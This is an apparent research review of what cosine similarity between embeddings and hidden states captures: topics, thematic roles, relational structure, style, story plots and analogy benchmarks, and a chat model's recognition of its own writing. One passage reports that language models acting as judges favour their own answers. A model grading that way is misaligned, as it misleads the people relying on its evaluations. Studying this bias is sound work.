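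Word2Vec instead fits the logarithm of R, shifted by a constant. Freyaldenhoven shows that vectors matching this target would preserve the same distances up to a bounded distortion, as long as every pair of words occurs together somewhere. Trained vectors only approximate the target, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to them.

The result for documents is simpler. The expected average of a document's word vectors is

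μ = θ₁c₁ + … + θ_K c_K

where c_k is the average word vector for topic k. This follows because the average weights each word's vector by the word's probability in the document, and that probability is itself a sum over topics with weights θ. It holds for any word vectors, even random ones. If the word vectors also reproduce R − 1, no topic is redundant and the topic mixtures vary enough, then documents with different mixtures always have different expected vectors. The distance between two documents then depends only on how their mixtures differ.

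Suppose the night clerk's story is 70% hotels and 30% memory, and the chatbot's self-description is 70% computing and 30% memory. If the topic vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between the two texts is 0.3² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 0.16. A story about a hotel breakfast, 70% hotels and 30% food, has a cosine of 0.84 with the clerk's story. The clerk's story and the self-description are close only to the extent that both use words about memory. Two stories that used the same words equally often would have the same vector, even if the guests forget the clerk in one and he forgets them in the other.

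A "topic" in this model is any set of words that tend to occur together. Formal vocabulary could count as a topic, so the theorem doesn't show that such embeddings capture subject rather than style.

The proofs also don't cover transformers, which give a word a different vector in each context. Freyaldenhoven did include a transformer embedding when clustering Claude Opus 4.8's descriptions of 363 American metropolitan areas. The transformer embedding's five clusters matched recognisable economic types, as did those from four methods that average word vectors. But 90% of the variation in the transformer's vectors lay within the clusters, so the vectors could reflect much besides these broad types.

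### Who did what to whom

The average of fixed word vectors is the same for "The lawyer saved the author" and "The author saved the lawyer". A transformer could distinguish them, because its hidden states depend on word order. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this difference affects the similarity of hidden states. The study varied two *thematic roles*: the agent, who performs an action, and the patient, who undergoes it.

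Their first experiment started from 94 simple sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author". Each had four variants.

| Variant | Main words | Construction | Roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attorney rescued the writer | Near-synonyms | Same | Same |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | Same | Passive | Same |
| The author saved the lawyer | Same | Same | Swapped |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer | Near-synonyms | Passive | Swapped |

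Either person could plausibly have saved the other, so only the grammar shows who did. Denning and colleagues tested BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Persimmon (8 billion), all without chat training. They took the hidden state at the final full stop or, in BERT, at a special token that stands for the whole sentence. They then standardised each coordinate and computed the cosine similarity between each variant and its original.

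In all four models, the sentence with swapped roles was closer to the original than the passive sentence with the same meaning. This was least consistent in Llama 2, where it would hold for an estimated 77% to 91% of such sentence sets. The results were similar across layers and when the researchers averaged over tokens. About 120 people who rated the same kinds of pairs instead judged the passive sentence closer.

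Wording also affected how close the models placed sentences. "The attorney rescued the writer" keeps the meaning and construction of the original, "The lawyer saved the author", but changes the words. The models placed it farther from the original than both the passive and "The author saved the lawyer", which reverses the roles. People rated the near-synonym version and the passive about equally similar to the original. The passive adds "was" and "by", so wording might also explain some of its distance from the original in the models.

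The second experiment used 12 constructions, from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". Each of the 50 sets had 24 sentences, with every construction appearing in both assignments of roles. In every model, pairs with fewer grammatical differences were closer, whether or not their roles matched. Pairs with matching roles were closer than pairs with swapped roles only when exactly one grammatical feature differed, and only in GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon. When no features differed, pairs with swapped roles were closer in all four models. That group presumably includes pairs with identical constructions, whose roles are always swapped. People rated pairs with matching roles as more similar whether one, two or three features differed.

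A small part of the hidden state might still encode the roles without much affecting the cosine similarity. Denning and colleagues therefore trained a linear classifier to judge, from the difference between two hidden states, whether the roles matched. They tested it on constructions it had not been trained on. Accuracy was mostly below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. It was highest at layer 5 of GPT-2, where it averaged about 63% but ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which constructions they held out.

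These figures may understate what the hidden states contain. Suppose that swapping the roles shifts a hidden state by r. Two sentences with opposite roles then differ by r or −r, depending on which comes first, and two sentences with matching roles differ by 0. A linear classifier can't separate 0 from both r and −r, because 0 lies between them, so the method works only if the pairs come in a consistent order. Denning and colleagues also note that the hidden states could encode roles nonlinearly.

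They found clearer evidence in *attention heads*, the parallel parts of an attention layer that each set how much one token draws on another. A classifier using the weights of a single head in BERT judged correctly in 79% of cases. In that head, verbs attended more to the agent than to the patient across most constructions. They tested only BERT this way because tokens in the other three models cannot attend to later tokens.

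BERT can therefore extract the roles, even though they have little influence on the overall similarity of its hidden states. Their influence may be small because similar text probably follows "The lawyer saved the author" and "The author saved the lawyer", so training does little to make the hidden states at the full stop differ. The models date from 2018 to 2023, and later ones may give roles more weight. But a low cosine between the clerk's story and the self-description would not show that a model had failed to encode the roles they share.

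### Relations without a shared direction

Two sets of concepts may have the same internal arrangement even if their vectors point in unrelated directions. For example, the change from icy to boiling water corresponds to the change from 1 °C to 100 °C. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (Cowley, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models arrange such sets in the same way.

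They first computed a difference-in-means vector for each concept, using 72 prompts, each with one reply that featured the concept and one that did not. Within each domain, they subtracted one concept's vector from another's to get a *move*, such as the move from "icy water" to "boiling water". They then measured the cosine distance between every two moves in the domain and computed the rank correlation between the two domains' tables of distances. This is representational similarity analysis applied within a single model.

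An experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a small chat model, compared 49 moves among 18 water words with the matching moves among Celsius temperatures. The correlation at layer 10 was 0.62. Random pairings averaged 0.31, and 95% of them scored below about 0.41. Their average was well above zero because moves that share an endpoint resemble each other anyway. But the average cosine between a water move and its matching temperature move was only 0.07, so the two domains were arranged similarly but had almost no common direction for "warmer".

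Cowley and colleagues repeated the test with three metaphors, argument as war, ideas as food, and importance as size. For example, they matched "attack" with "criticise" and "digest" with "comprehend". The training texts used every word literally, so none compared the two domains. In Gemma, all three metaphors scored above chance at all four layers tested. In two models with 32 billion parameters, argument as war and importance as size scored above chance at every layer, but ideas as food did so at only two layers in one model and three in the other. In Gemma, ideas as food lost significance at one layer when the researchers removed a single pair with an ineffective vector. Matching moves had average cosines of 0.07 to 0.25, which is low but above chance.

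The test closest to the clerk and chatbot example mostly failed. It compared five professions by six roles, so that a doctor, patient and clinic corresponded to a lawyer, client and law firm. In Gemma, only two of the ten pairs of professions scored above chance. Cowley and colleagues suspect that the professions are too alike in other ways, since vectors from different professions had cosines of 0.70 to 0.78 even before subtraction. Six roles also allow only 720 possible pairings, which limits the test's power. They acknowledge that models may also treat these analogies differently.

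The evidence for shared arrangements is promising but has weaknesses. Many of the temperature vectors represented their concepts poorly. In one check at layer 10 of Gemma, 153 of 400 never steered the model successfully. Researchers must also specify in advance which concepts correspond, and a matching arrangement does not show that the model uses it to compare the domains.

These results still show a limit of comparing whole texts by cosine similarity. If the clerk relates to his binder as the model relates to its training, the difference between the vectors for clerk and binder may resemble the difference between the vectors for model and training, but the vectors for the two whole texts could be far apart.

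### Choosing what counts as close

Word2Vec's choice of context, next-word prediction and an embedding model's training pairs all affect which texts end up close together. Two texts are therefore close only relative to a training objective, which developers can change.

Researchers usually train style embeddings using authorship. *STEB* (2026), a benchmark for style embeddings, describes models that learn to place texts by the same author together and texts by different authors apart. Authors tend to return to the same subjects, so a model could partly succeed by recognising topics. To reduce this effect, one method uses only matching pairs with the same author but different topics. Another hides some of the content words during training.

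Neither step guarantees that the content is gone. *Style or Content?* (2026) checks for remaining content using passages that exist in several styles. It freezes a trained style classifier, fits a linear projection of the classifier's internal vectors, and tests whether a passage's nearest neighbour in another style is the same passage. If it often is, the supposed style vectors still contain content.

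Separating content from style can also fail because the style part captures something narrower than style. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) splits a headline's embedding into a content part and a style part, each trained on pairs of texts. For example, a headline about Queen Camilla's children is paired with a rewording to train the content part, and with one about a professor's students to train the style part. The separation did not work very well, because the style part mostly captured grammatical structure. Headlines with the same structure usually share a style, but headlines can also share a style when their structures differ.

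Other methods let the user choose the basis of comparison each time. *Focusing Condition* (2026) tests embeddings that depend on a stated condition, partly by grouping Amazon reviews by star rating or by product category. Very positive reviews of a kettle and a novel should be close together when the condition is star rating and far apart when it is product category.

*The Critical Role of Aspects in Measuring Document Similarity* (2026) compares documents on a named aspect without retraining the embedding model. It extracts the passages in each document that bear on the aspect, embeds only those, and takes the cosine similarity of the embeddings. With "memory" as the aspect, the method would leave out most of the text about the hotel and compare the passages about the clerk's forgetting with those about the chatbot's. The score might well be high, but the person who named the aspect would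 already have identified much of what the two texts share.

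## Can two stories be close because they share a plot and not a topic?

If a model places two stories close together even though their settings and characters differ, it may be responding to their shared plot. Researchers have tested this on thousands of stories, and the results depend heavily on which wrong answers the model has to choose from. In one dataset, the same embedding model picks the right story 84% of the time when that story looks more like the original, and 1% of the time when the wrong story does.

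### Matching relations instead of objects

Most of this research builds on *structure-mapping*, a theory of analogy that the psychologist Dedre Gentner published in 1983. As *ARN* (Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues, 2023) summarises it, the theory describes a situation in terms of objects, their attributes and the relations between them. Two situations are analogous if their relations match, even if their objects have nothing in common. Connected systems of relations count for more than isolated ones. A cook who looks up a recipe shares one relation with the chatbot, since both depend on something prepared earlier. The night clerk shares several connected relations with the chatbot, since he forgets and therefore relies on a binder that others prepared.

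The account of another chatbot shares both its relations and its subject with the self-description, so it is a *near analogy*. The clerk's story shares only the relations, so it is a *far analogy*. The news item about data centres shares only the subject, which Gentner calls "mere appearance". In a test, a wrong answer that shares only the subject is a *near distractor*, and one that shares neither, like the bread recipe, is a *far distractor*.

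In 1993, Gentner and two colleagues wrote a set of story problems in which the candidate answers share a subject. Inani, Kabra and colleagues tested language models on 18 problems from this set in *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (2025). In one problem, a school principal raises his own salary but not the teachers', and a teacher sets fire to his office in revenge. Both candidate stories are about a sailor, a captain who announces a holiday for himself alone, and an attack on the captain's cabin. The announcement provokes the attack in the correct match, while in the other story the sailor attacks out of impatience before the announcement.

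The cosine between BERT's vectors was higher for the right story in 14 of the 18 problems (78%). Guessing would do at least that well about 1.5% of the time. People were right 84.7% of the time. This looks like evidence that cosine similarity can reflect causal structure, but the right and wrong stories had similar scores, and the size of the difference had almost no correlation with how easy people found the problem (−0.03). Wording may also have helped. In the example, the teacher "decided to take revenge" and the sailor in the right story "decided to get revenge", while the wrong story doesn't mention revenge.

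### Stories that share a proverb

Sourati and colleagues built a much larger test from 2,500 short narratives, each written to fit one of 250 proverbs. They count two narratives as analogous if they share a proverb. Their dataset, ARN, has 1,096 questions, each about which of two narratives is analogous to a third.

*When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) quotes one of the hardest questions. A new chief executive rushes into a bid for a startup, and months later it turns out to cost a fortune and bring little benefit. In the right answer, someone looks back on several occasions when they put too much oil in the fryer and burned the turkey. Both stories illustrate the proverb that hindsight is always twenty-twenty. In the distractor, another new chief executive wants to change the microchip in a laptop and realises that the company will have to redesign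 the whole machine.

To control how alike the narratives look, Sourati and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to extract the characters, relationships, actions, goals and locations from each one. They compared these element by element with SBERT, an embedding model, and called a distractor "near" if at least three of the five matched. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, which would be 50% by guessing.

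| | Near analogy, far distractor | Near analogy, near distractor | Far analogy, far distractor | Far analogy, near distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT cosine | 84.3 | 71.5 | 12.6 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 94.0 | 92.5 | 57.1 | 29.1 |
| People | 98.6 | 97.2 | 96.8 | 91.4 |

The 1% score results partly from how the researchers built the test. For each far analogy, they took the narratives with the same proverb as the original and chose the one that SBERT placed farthest from it. They then tested SBERT on these analogies. The score therefore shows that surface and structure can be separated almost completely, but it doesn't measure how often they diverge in ordinary text. A program could also score 99% on the hardest questions without detecting any analogy, by always choosing the story that SBERT rates as less similar.

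The questions with a near analogy and a near distractor are a fairer test of SBERT, since both candidates look like the original. SBERT chose correctly 71.5% of the time. But GPT-3.5 drafted the near analogies from a list of elements to include, and the researchers then edited them, so they may still share more wording with the original than the distractors do.

A shared proverb is also a loose standard for structural similarity. The chief executive and the cook both recognise a mistake too late, but it is hard to say what in the turkey story corresponds to the startup. The clerk's story matches the self-description part by part, although no proverb fits both. A model could be good at recognising one kind of match and bad at recognising the other.

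### What would guessing score?

McGovern and colleagues used ARN to compare what a model's hidden states contain with what the model answers when asked. For each narrative, they assembled a pool of candidates, some with the same proverb (the true parallels) and some without, and ranked them by similarity to the narrative. They scored each ranking by its *average precision*, which is calculated by finding, for each true parallel, the share of true parallels among the candidates ranked at or above it, then averaging these shares. If there are two true parallels and they rank first and fourth, the score is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1. The mean score over all narratives is the *mean average precision*, or MAP.

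The study covered Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. In the 1-billion model, the researchers averaged the hidden states over each narrative and ranked candidates by cosine similarity or with a trained probe. The probe received both averaged vectors and the absolute differences and products of their coordinates. The researchers also gave chat models the narrative with 20 candidates in random order and asked them to score each candidate.

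| Method | Model | MAP |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between hidden states | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.324 |
| Linear probe | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.347 |
| Small neural network as probe | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.351 |
| Prompting | Llama 1B, chat version | 0.349 |
| Prompting | Llama 8B, chat version | 0.348 |
| Prompting | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.816 |
| Prompting | GPT-5.2 | 0.818 |

McGovern and colleagues call the probes' performance moderate and conclude that the hidden states encode narrative parallels weakly. They don't report what a random ranking would score, but it can be estimated. If R of n candidates are true parallels, the expected average precision of a random order is

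[H + (R − 1)(n − H)/(n − 1)] / n

where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. With 20 candidates, five of them true parallels, this comes to 0.35. The study doesn't give the number of true parallels, but another of its measures suggests that 0.35 is close to chance. The prompted Llama models put a true parallel above a non-parallel in only 49% and 45% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%.

The pools for the probes may have had a different mix of candidates, but if the mix was similar, the best probe did no better than chance and cosine did slightly worse. A score below chance would not be surprising, since ARN's far analogies were chosen for looking unlike the original. Scores were nearly the same at every layer, between 0.33 and 0.35, as they would be if no layer contained a usable signal. The hidden states may therefore contain no information about shared proverbs that these methods can extract.

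The gap between 0.32 and 0.82 is large, but it is between the hidden states of a very small model and the answers of two frontier models, whose hidden states outside researchers cannot examine. Cosines between GPT-5.2's hidden states might do much better than cosines between Llama 1B's.

### When closeness comes from position

McGovern and colleagues also tested their methods on 80 Latin sermons by Augustine of Hippo, in which an expert had marked phrases with parallel constructions, such as "health might be wounded, life might die". The task was to rank a phrase's true parallels above other phrases from the same sermon. Ranking by the cosine between hidden states in the 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.89, and the best probe scored 0.93.

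These high scores may reflect how near the phrases are to each other in the text, rather than hidden states capturing their form. Parallel phrases usually stand next to each other, and a classifier given only the number of tokens between two phrases scored 0.98. Adding the hidden states made no real difference. The researchers had run each sermon through the model whole before extracting the phrases, so neighbouring phrases had almost the same preceding text. Their hidden states may have been close for that reason alone.

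The prompted Llama models scored only 0.17 to 0.18 on the sermons. McGovern and colleagues take this as a sign that the models encode the parallels but can't use them when following instructions. But they had shuffled the candidates in the prompts to remove clues about position, and losing those clues may explain some of the gap. Shared context would also affect the result if someone put the clerk's story and the chatbot's self-description into one conversation and compared their hidden states, so the model has to process each text separately.

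### Asking people which plot is closer

For SemEval-2026 Task 4, Hatzel and colleagues asked people which of two stories was more similar to a third, the *anchor*, and invited research teams to build systems that would give the same answers. The stories were plot summaries from Wikipedia, four to eight sentences long.

Two random plots rarely have much in common, so the organisers needed a way to find promising candidates. They used *story-emb*, an embedding model that two of them had trained on stories in 2024. It still retained some of the ordinary text similarity of e5, the general embedding model on which they had built it. To reduce this, they ranked candidates by

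sim_story − β (sim_sentence)^α

where sim_story is the similarity of two summaries under story-emb and sim_sentence is their similarity under e5. They set β to 0.5 and α to 1.5 or 2.

Suppose the news item about data centres has a story similarity of 0.80 and a sentence similarity of 0.90 to the chatbot's self-description, while the clerk's story has 0.70 and 0.60. By story similarity alone, the news item is closer. With β = 0.5 and α = 2, the news item scores 0.80 − 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.395 and the clerk's story scores 0.70 − 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.52, so the clerk's story now ranks higher. A larger α reduces the penalty for moderate sentence similarity much more than for very high sentence similarity. At α = 5, the news item would lose 0.30 and the clerk's story only 0.04.

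The formula assumes that story-emb's score is the sum of sentence similarity and story similarity, which Hatzel and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. The right β also depends on the scale of the cosines, which differs between embedding models, so a value that suits e5 might remove too much or too little with another model.

For each randomly chosen anchor, the organisers took the story with the highest corrected score as the expected answer. The distractor came from the 98th or 99th percentile, so it was also among the closest stories in the collection. The organisers asked two commercial language models which candidate was closer to the anchor and kept only the triples on which the models disagreed. At least two people judged each remaining triple. When they disagreed, the organisers collected a third judgement or dropped the triple. This left 1,039 triples.

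In Track A, systems compared the stories directly. In Track B, they had to produce one vector per story, and the organisers compared the vectors using cosine similarity.

| System | Track | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | Both | 50% |
| Word overlap | A | 56.25% |
| GPT-4o-mini, simple prompt | A | 67% |
| Best system | A | 78% |
| MiniLM, a small embedding model | B | 58.5% |
| story-emb | B | 63.25% |
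| e5 | B | 66.75% |
| Best system | B | 72% |

Ordinary embeddings therefore reflect something about plot, even on triples chosen to be difficult. But e5 may be detecting genre. Across the competing systems, accuracy correlated at 0.67 with how often a story's nearest neighbours shared its genre. Stories in the same genre can share a topic as well as a plot, as two heist films share safes, guards and getaway cars.

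Story-emb did worse than e5, but this is weak evidence that training on stories was useless, because the selection process made the comparison unfair. Story-emb had already placed both candidates very close to the anchor. The highest-scoring story in a large collection is also likely to be one whose similarity the model overestimates, so the triples contain many of story-emb's own mistakes. Hatzel and colleagues report that annotators often preferred the intended distractor. The two models' scores also differed by only 14 of the 400 test triples.

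Disagreement and errors in the human labels limit how well any system can score. Agreement between annotators was 0.33 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Hatzel and colleagues estimate that a single annotator is right about 78% of the time and that at most 89% of the final labels are correct. The best Track A system was therefore about as accurate as a single annotator.

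Annotators also marked whether the theme, the course of action or the outcome had influenced their choice. Agreement on these reasons was close to chance, between 0.05 and 0.11. People can agree that two plots are close without agreeing why, so it is hard to say exactly what a system with a high score has detected.

### Removing the topic before comparing

Names are the easiest part of a topic to remove. In *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 4*, Tran and Dinh (2026) replaced them with labels such as "Character_A" and "Location_1", using the same label each time a name recurred. They trained four embedding models on artificial story triples, with and without the replacement. The best model improved from 66.5% to 69.25% on Track A, but the other three got worse, by 0.75 to 3.25 percentage points. Removing names therefore doesn't reliably help, and it would leave the night clerk's hotel, guests and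 binder in place.

Another approach is to train the embedding model to ignore surface details. *Contrastive Learning with Narrative Twins for Modeling Story Salience* (Sterner, Lascarides and Keller, 2026) uses *narrative twins*, stories with the same plot but different surface details. It trains a model to distinguish a story from its twin and from a distractor with similar surface details and a different plot. Topic is misleading in such training data, so a model that relied on it would do badly.

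The researchers used the vectors to find the most important events in a story, and these vectors did better than those from a model trained only to fill in missing words. This task is different from matching plots across topics. Sterner and colleagues also found that when no twins are available, dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, can produce two versions of the same story's vector to serve as twins. Such twins share their topic as well as their plot, so only the distractors would discourage the model from relying on topic.

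A third option is to rewrite each story in general terms before embedding it. The best Track B system in the SemEval task extracted a description of each story's course of action and embedded only that. D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, had GPT-5 reduce stories to their themes, actions and outcomes before another model embedded them. The cosine similarities between those embeddings agreed with 82% of human judgements on 100 triples. The stories in each triple answered the same writing prompt, so a difference in subject was less likely to determine the result.

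Agreement varied widely around that average. It was 100% in triples where the anchor and one candidate came from the same language model and the other candidate came from a person. It was 50%, the same as guessing, when the anchor came from a person and the two candidates came from different language models. D K and Hatzel also found that language models' stories resemble one another in plot more than people's stories do, so many of these triples may have been easy.

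Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives*, combined rewriting with an explicit version of structure-mapping. A language model first splits each story into events and describes each event in general terms. For example, "Johnny had too many projects" becomes "tasks workload". The program then matches pairs of events between the two stories. If events a and b in one story are matched with c and d in the other, the match scores

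½ [cos(a, c) + cos(b, d)]

The program combines the highest-scoring matches, as long as no event corresponds to more than one event in the other story.

Without the rewriting step, the program chose the right far analogy in ARN 20% to 24% of the time. With it, accuracy rose to about 46%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. Rewriting therefore removed much of the distractor's advantage but gave no positive evidence that the program matched stories by structure. On *StoryAnalogy*, a dataset with four options per question, accuracy rose from 16–17% to as much as 46%, well above the 25% expected from guessing.

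The score compares individual events and does not directly measure whether one causes another, so any causal structure has to be in the descriptions that the language model generates. Other methods that rewrite texts before comparing them also depend on what the rewriting includes. For example, someone could summarise both the clerk's story and the self-description as "an assistant without memories relies on prepared material". The two summaries would have a cosine of 1, but only because the rewriting turned the texts' shared structure into a shared topic.

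### What happens inside the model

Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, examined how models complete analogies such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to". They tested Llama 2, Gemma and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They kept only analogies for which the model knew both facts, and excluded those it could complete without the second term (here, "Jane Austen"). Failures were therefore more likely to come from trouble handling the relation than from missing knowledge.

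They first blocked the final token's attention to individual earlier tokens, a few layers at a time. Blocking "*Persuasion*" had little effect, but blocking "Jane Austen" or "*1984*" in the middle and upper layers often changed the answer. The hidden states for "Jane Austen" apparently already contained the information the model needed from the first half of the analogy.

The researchers copied these hidden states into other prompts designed to make the model describe what the states contained. Some prompts asked for a description of the person or thing, and others gave examples of relations such as "capital of" and asked for the relation. The states contained information about the person or thing whether or not the model later completed the analogy correctly, but the relation could be recovered much less often when the model failed.

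They then tried to repair the failures by replacing the first pair of words with a pair that had the same relation, taken from an analogy the same model had solved. This corrected 32.3% to 38.4% of the failed cases, depending on the model, so the model had probably failed to extract the relation from the original pair. In the remaining cases they used *patching*, copying a hidden state from one place in the network to another. They copied the hidden state of the second word, "Jane Austen" in the example, to the position of "as", which corrected 25.9% to 38.1% of these cases.

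The successful patches suggest that a model can represent a relation and still fail to apply it to a new pair. But Lee and colleagues report the gain from the best combination of layers they tried, which makes patching look more effective than it would with a combination chosen in advance. The patches also covered only three relations: a book's author, a work's composer and a country's official language.

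Earlier work looked for vectors that represent relations directly. When a model sees several examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, its hidden states can contain a compact representation of that task, which Todd and colleagues (2024) called a *function vector*. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) studied *concept vectors* as a possible basis for analogy, and the limits of how abstract they are. Lee and colleagues point out that this research mostly covers simple tasks, such as opposites and colour matching, and explains little about how models use the vectors in more complex reasoning. The prompts in these experiments also repeat the relation several times, while the clerk's story contains its relations only once, among many other details.

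Lee and colleagues tested whole stories using questions from *StoryAnalogy*. Each question had a source story, an analogous story and a distractor that shared many nouns with the source. The researchers trained linear probes on the outputs of individual attention heads to tell whether two stories were analogous or only similar in vocabulary. In layers 20 to 30 of a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, the probes averaged 82.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

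Lee and colleagues conclude that the model represents analogical structure separately from vocabulary. But the distractors were chosen because they repeat the source's nouns, and the analogous stories share few nouns with it. A probe could therefore separate the two groups by detecting repeated nouns, without any information about structure.

Their other measure is harder to explain by repeated words. For each token in the source story, they found the token in the other story whose hidden state had the highest cosine similarity to it. The two tokens counted as a match if the same was true in reverse. They then divided the number of matches by the number of tokens in the shorter story. In one pair of stories, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs".

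When the model answered correctly, the source had more mutual matches with the analogous story than with the distractor, especially in the middle layers. When it answered wrongly, the distractor had more matches in most layers. Repeated nouns should favour the distractor, so the result for correct answers is evidence that cosines between individual tokens can reflect corresponding roles. This is a correlation, because the researchers did not change the matches to see whether the answers changed.

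For the clerk's story, this suggests looking for matches such as "binder" with "trained" and "shift" with "conversations". Averaging over the whole text could hide these matches, much as BERT's sentence vectors largely hid who did what to whom.

### Comparing stories together or separately

Lee and colleagues measured these matches while the model was answering a question about the stories. Attention can then bring information from one story into the hidden states of the other, and the question specifies what kind of match to look for. Neither is possible when a model turns each story into a vector separately. The same vector for the clerk's story is used to compare it with stories about a chatbot, a patient with amnesia and other hotel employees, and the model computes that vector before anyone has specified which comparison matters.

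This may explain much of the difference between the two SemEval tracks. The same team won both, scoring 78% when its system could compare stories directly and 72% when it had to embed each one separately. Hatzel and colleagues note a similar pattern in search systems, which almost always do better when they process a query and a document together.

A current chat model might therefore explain how the clerk resembles a chatbot if someone gave it both texts and asked. But it would have worked out the analogy in response to the question, and its hidden states for the clerk's story alone could still be closer to those for any other hotel story than to those for its self-description.

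## Can a model recognise its own writing whatever the topic?

Someone who knows a chat model well may guess that it wrote both a bread recipe and advice to a nervous driver, even though the two share neither a topic nor a plot. Models can sometimes recognise their own writing too, but they often do little better than guessing. A classifier that uses a model's hidden states does far better and can separate the model's summaries from people's almost perfectly. In both cases the texts are close mainly because of how they are written, unlike the night clerk's story and a chatbot's self-description.

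A model has no memory of texts it wrote in earlier conversations. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests for language models, therefore defines self-recognition as inferring authorship from patterns in a text.

### Telling its own texts from people's

Ackerman and Panickssery tested Llama3-8b-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion parameters, on four datasets. In three of them (CNN, XSUM and DOLLY), the model and a person had each summarised the same articles or extracted information from them. In the fourth (SAD), the model had continued passages whose original continuations people had written.

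In the *paired* test, the model saw both versions and had to choose its own. It could use length as a clue, because its texts were longer than people's in every dataset except DOLLY. When the researchers trimmed all the texts to the same length, the model could still tell its writing from people's, but it lost most or all of its ability to tell it from other chat models' writing. It may therefore have been recognising how chat models write in general.

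In the *single-text* test, the researchers showed the model one text at a time and asked whether it had written that text. They counted a pair as correct if the model gave "Yes" a higher probability for its own text than for the other version, even if it would have said "Yes" to both. The table shows the percentage of correct pairs; guessing would give 50%. For the last column, the researchers removed the article or opening passage and the writing instructions, and added a fifth dataset of answers to questions from the website Quora.

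| Dataset | Chat model | Base model | Chat model without context |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 57.2 | 50.0 | 53.2 |
| XSUM | 61.0 | 50.3 | 40.6 |
| DOLLY | 52.3 | 49.5 | 52.2 |
| SAD | 65.8 | 48.5 | 65.6 |
| Quora answers | – | – | 62.3 |

With context, the chat model did better than chance on every dataset except DOLLY. The base model, which has not had the *post-training* that turns a model into an assistant, was at chance throughout. Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that the chat model learned what its own writing is like during post-training. The base model may also have failed because it had not learned to answer such questions. It did respond to length in the paired test, but it judged the longer texts to be someone else's.

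Without the article, the model could not recognise its own short summaries, and on XSUM it did worse than chance. With the article, it could compare the facts in a summary with those it would have chosen, so its success on CNN and XSUM may have depended partly on content. The continuations and Quora answers were much longer, at about 400 tokens, and the model recognised them above chance from the text alone.

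### Does the model go by perplexity?

A model writes by choosing tokens that it considers likely, so it should find its own texts unusually predictable. The standard measure of this is *perplexity*. For a text of T tokens x₁ to x_T, it is

exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁))

where p is the probability that the model gave each token after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1/10, the perplexity would be 10.

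Perplexity would have helped Llama3-8b-Instruct recognise its own writing. In SAD, its own continuation had the lower perplexity in 99% of pairs, yet the correlation between the perplexity ratio and the model's choice was −0.04. That correlation did not exceed 0.16 in any comparison. In most cases, the model would have done better by choosing the text with the lower perplexity.

Perplexity is also a popular explanation for why models prefer their own answers when they act as judges. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) sorted answers by their perplexity for each judge. Even among the quarter of answers with the lowest perplexity, judges favoured their own on coding tasks (a ratio of 1.48), though barely on health questions (1.03). On coding tasks, the ratio was 1.88 for answers that a judge identified as its own. Recognition may cause this preference,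 but a judge might also identify an answer as its own because it considers the answer good.

### Building the self-recognition vector

Ackerman and Panickssery looked for a direction in the model's hidden states that corresponds to authorship. They started with 734 pairs of texts on which the model had been confident and correct. They showed it each text again and asked who had written it, with answers such as "A) Someone else" and "B) Me". They varied the wording and balanced the answer letters. They kept only the 290 pairs in which the model was right about both texts.

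For each layer, the researchers computed the difference-in-means direction between the model's own texts and the human ones. The most useful hidden states came from the last token before the model's answer.

The result might still reflect a preference for particular answer words. The researchers therefore built a *nuisance vector* from prompts that simply told the model to output "A" or "B", "Yes" or "No", or words such as "I" and "He". If v is the original vector and n is the nuisance vector, both of length one, then

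v′ = v − (v·n)n

removes the part of v that lies along n. For example, if v is (0.6, 0.8) and n is (1, 0), this leaves (0, 0.8).

The pairs used to compute the vector included only texts whose authorship the model judged correctly. Because its answer always matched the true author, difference-in-means can't separate a direction for "text in my manner" from a direction for "I am about to say that I wrote this".

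Steering worked best at layers 14 to 16, where adding three to six times the vector was enough to control the model's answer for every text. Adding the vector at layer 16 did not change the answers in an unrelated test about people's names, so the effect was not just a general tendency to agree.

The researchers also removed the vector from the hidden states at layer 16. The model then claimed authorship in fewer than 30% of cases, down from about 50%. But its claims fell whether or not it had written the text, so the vector seems to affect how often the model claims authorship more than how well it distinguishes its own writing from other text.

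Another experiment, called *colouring*, changed only the hidden states of the text being judged. Adding the vector to a text made the model more likely to claim the text as its own, and subtracting it made the model less likely to do so. Removing the vector from the text had much less effect. It lowered the probability of the correct answer in 55.6% and 58.1% of single-text trials on the two datasets, where 50% would mean no effect. The vector can therefore change how the model judges a text, but the model seems to rely on it only slightly when reading one.

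### Cheerful texts score high, unpleasant and technical ones low

To find out what the vector responds to, Ackerman and Panickssery looked for the texts with the largest positive and negative projections onto it. The highest-scoring texts were cheerful and conversational. They included reassurance for a person who felt they had lost control of their personal life, a request for drivers to give motorcyclists room, a giggling conversation in a Chanel shop, and praise for people who donate socks. The lowest-scoring texts included an irritated comment telling someone to stop replying, a hobbyist's explanation of how to light a plaque, and the end of a technical review of computing infrastructure.

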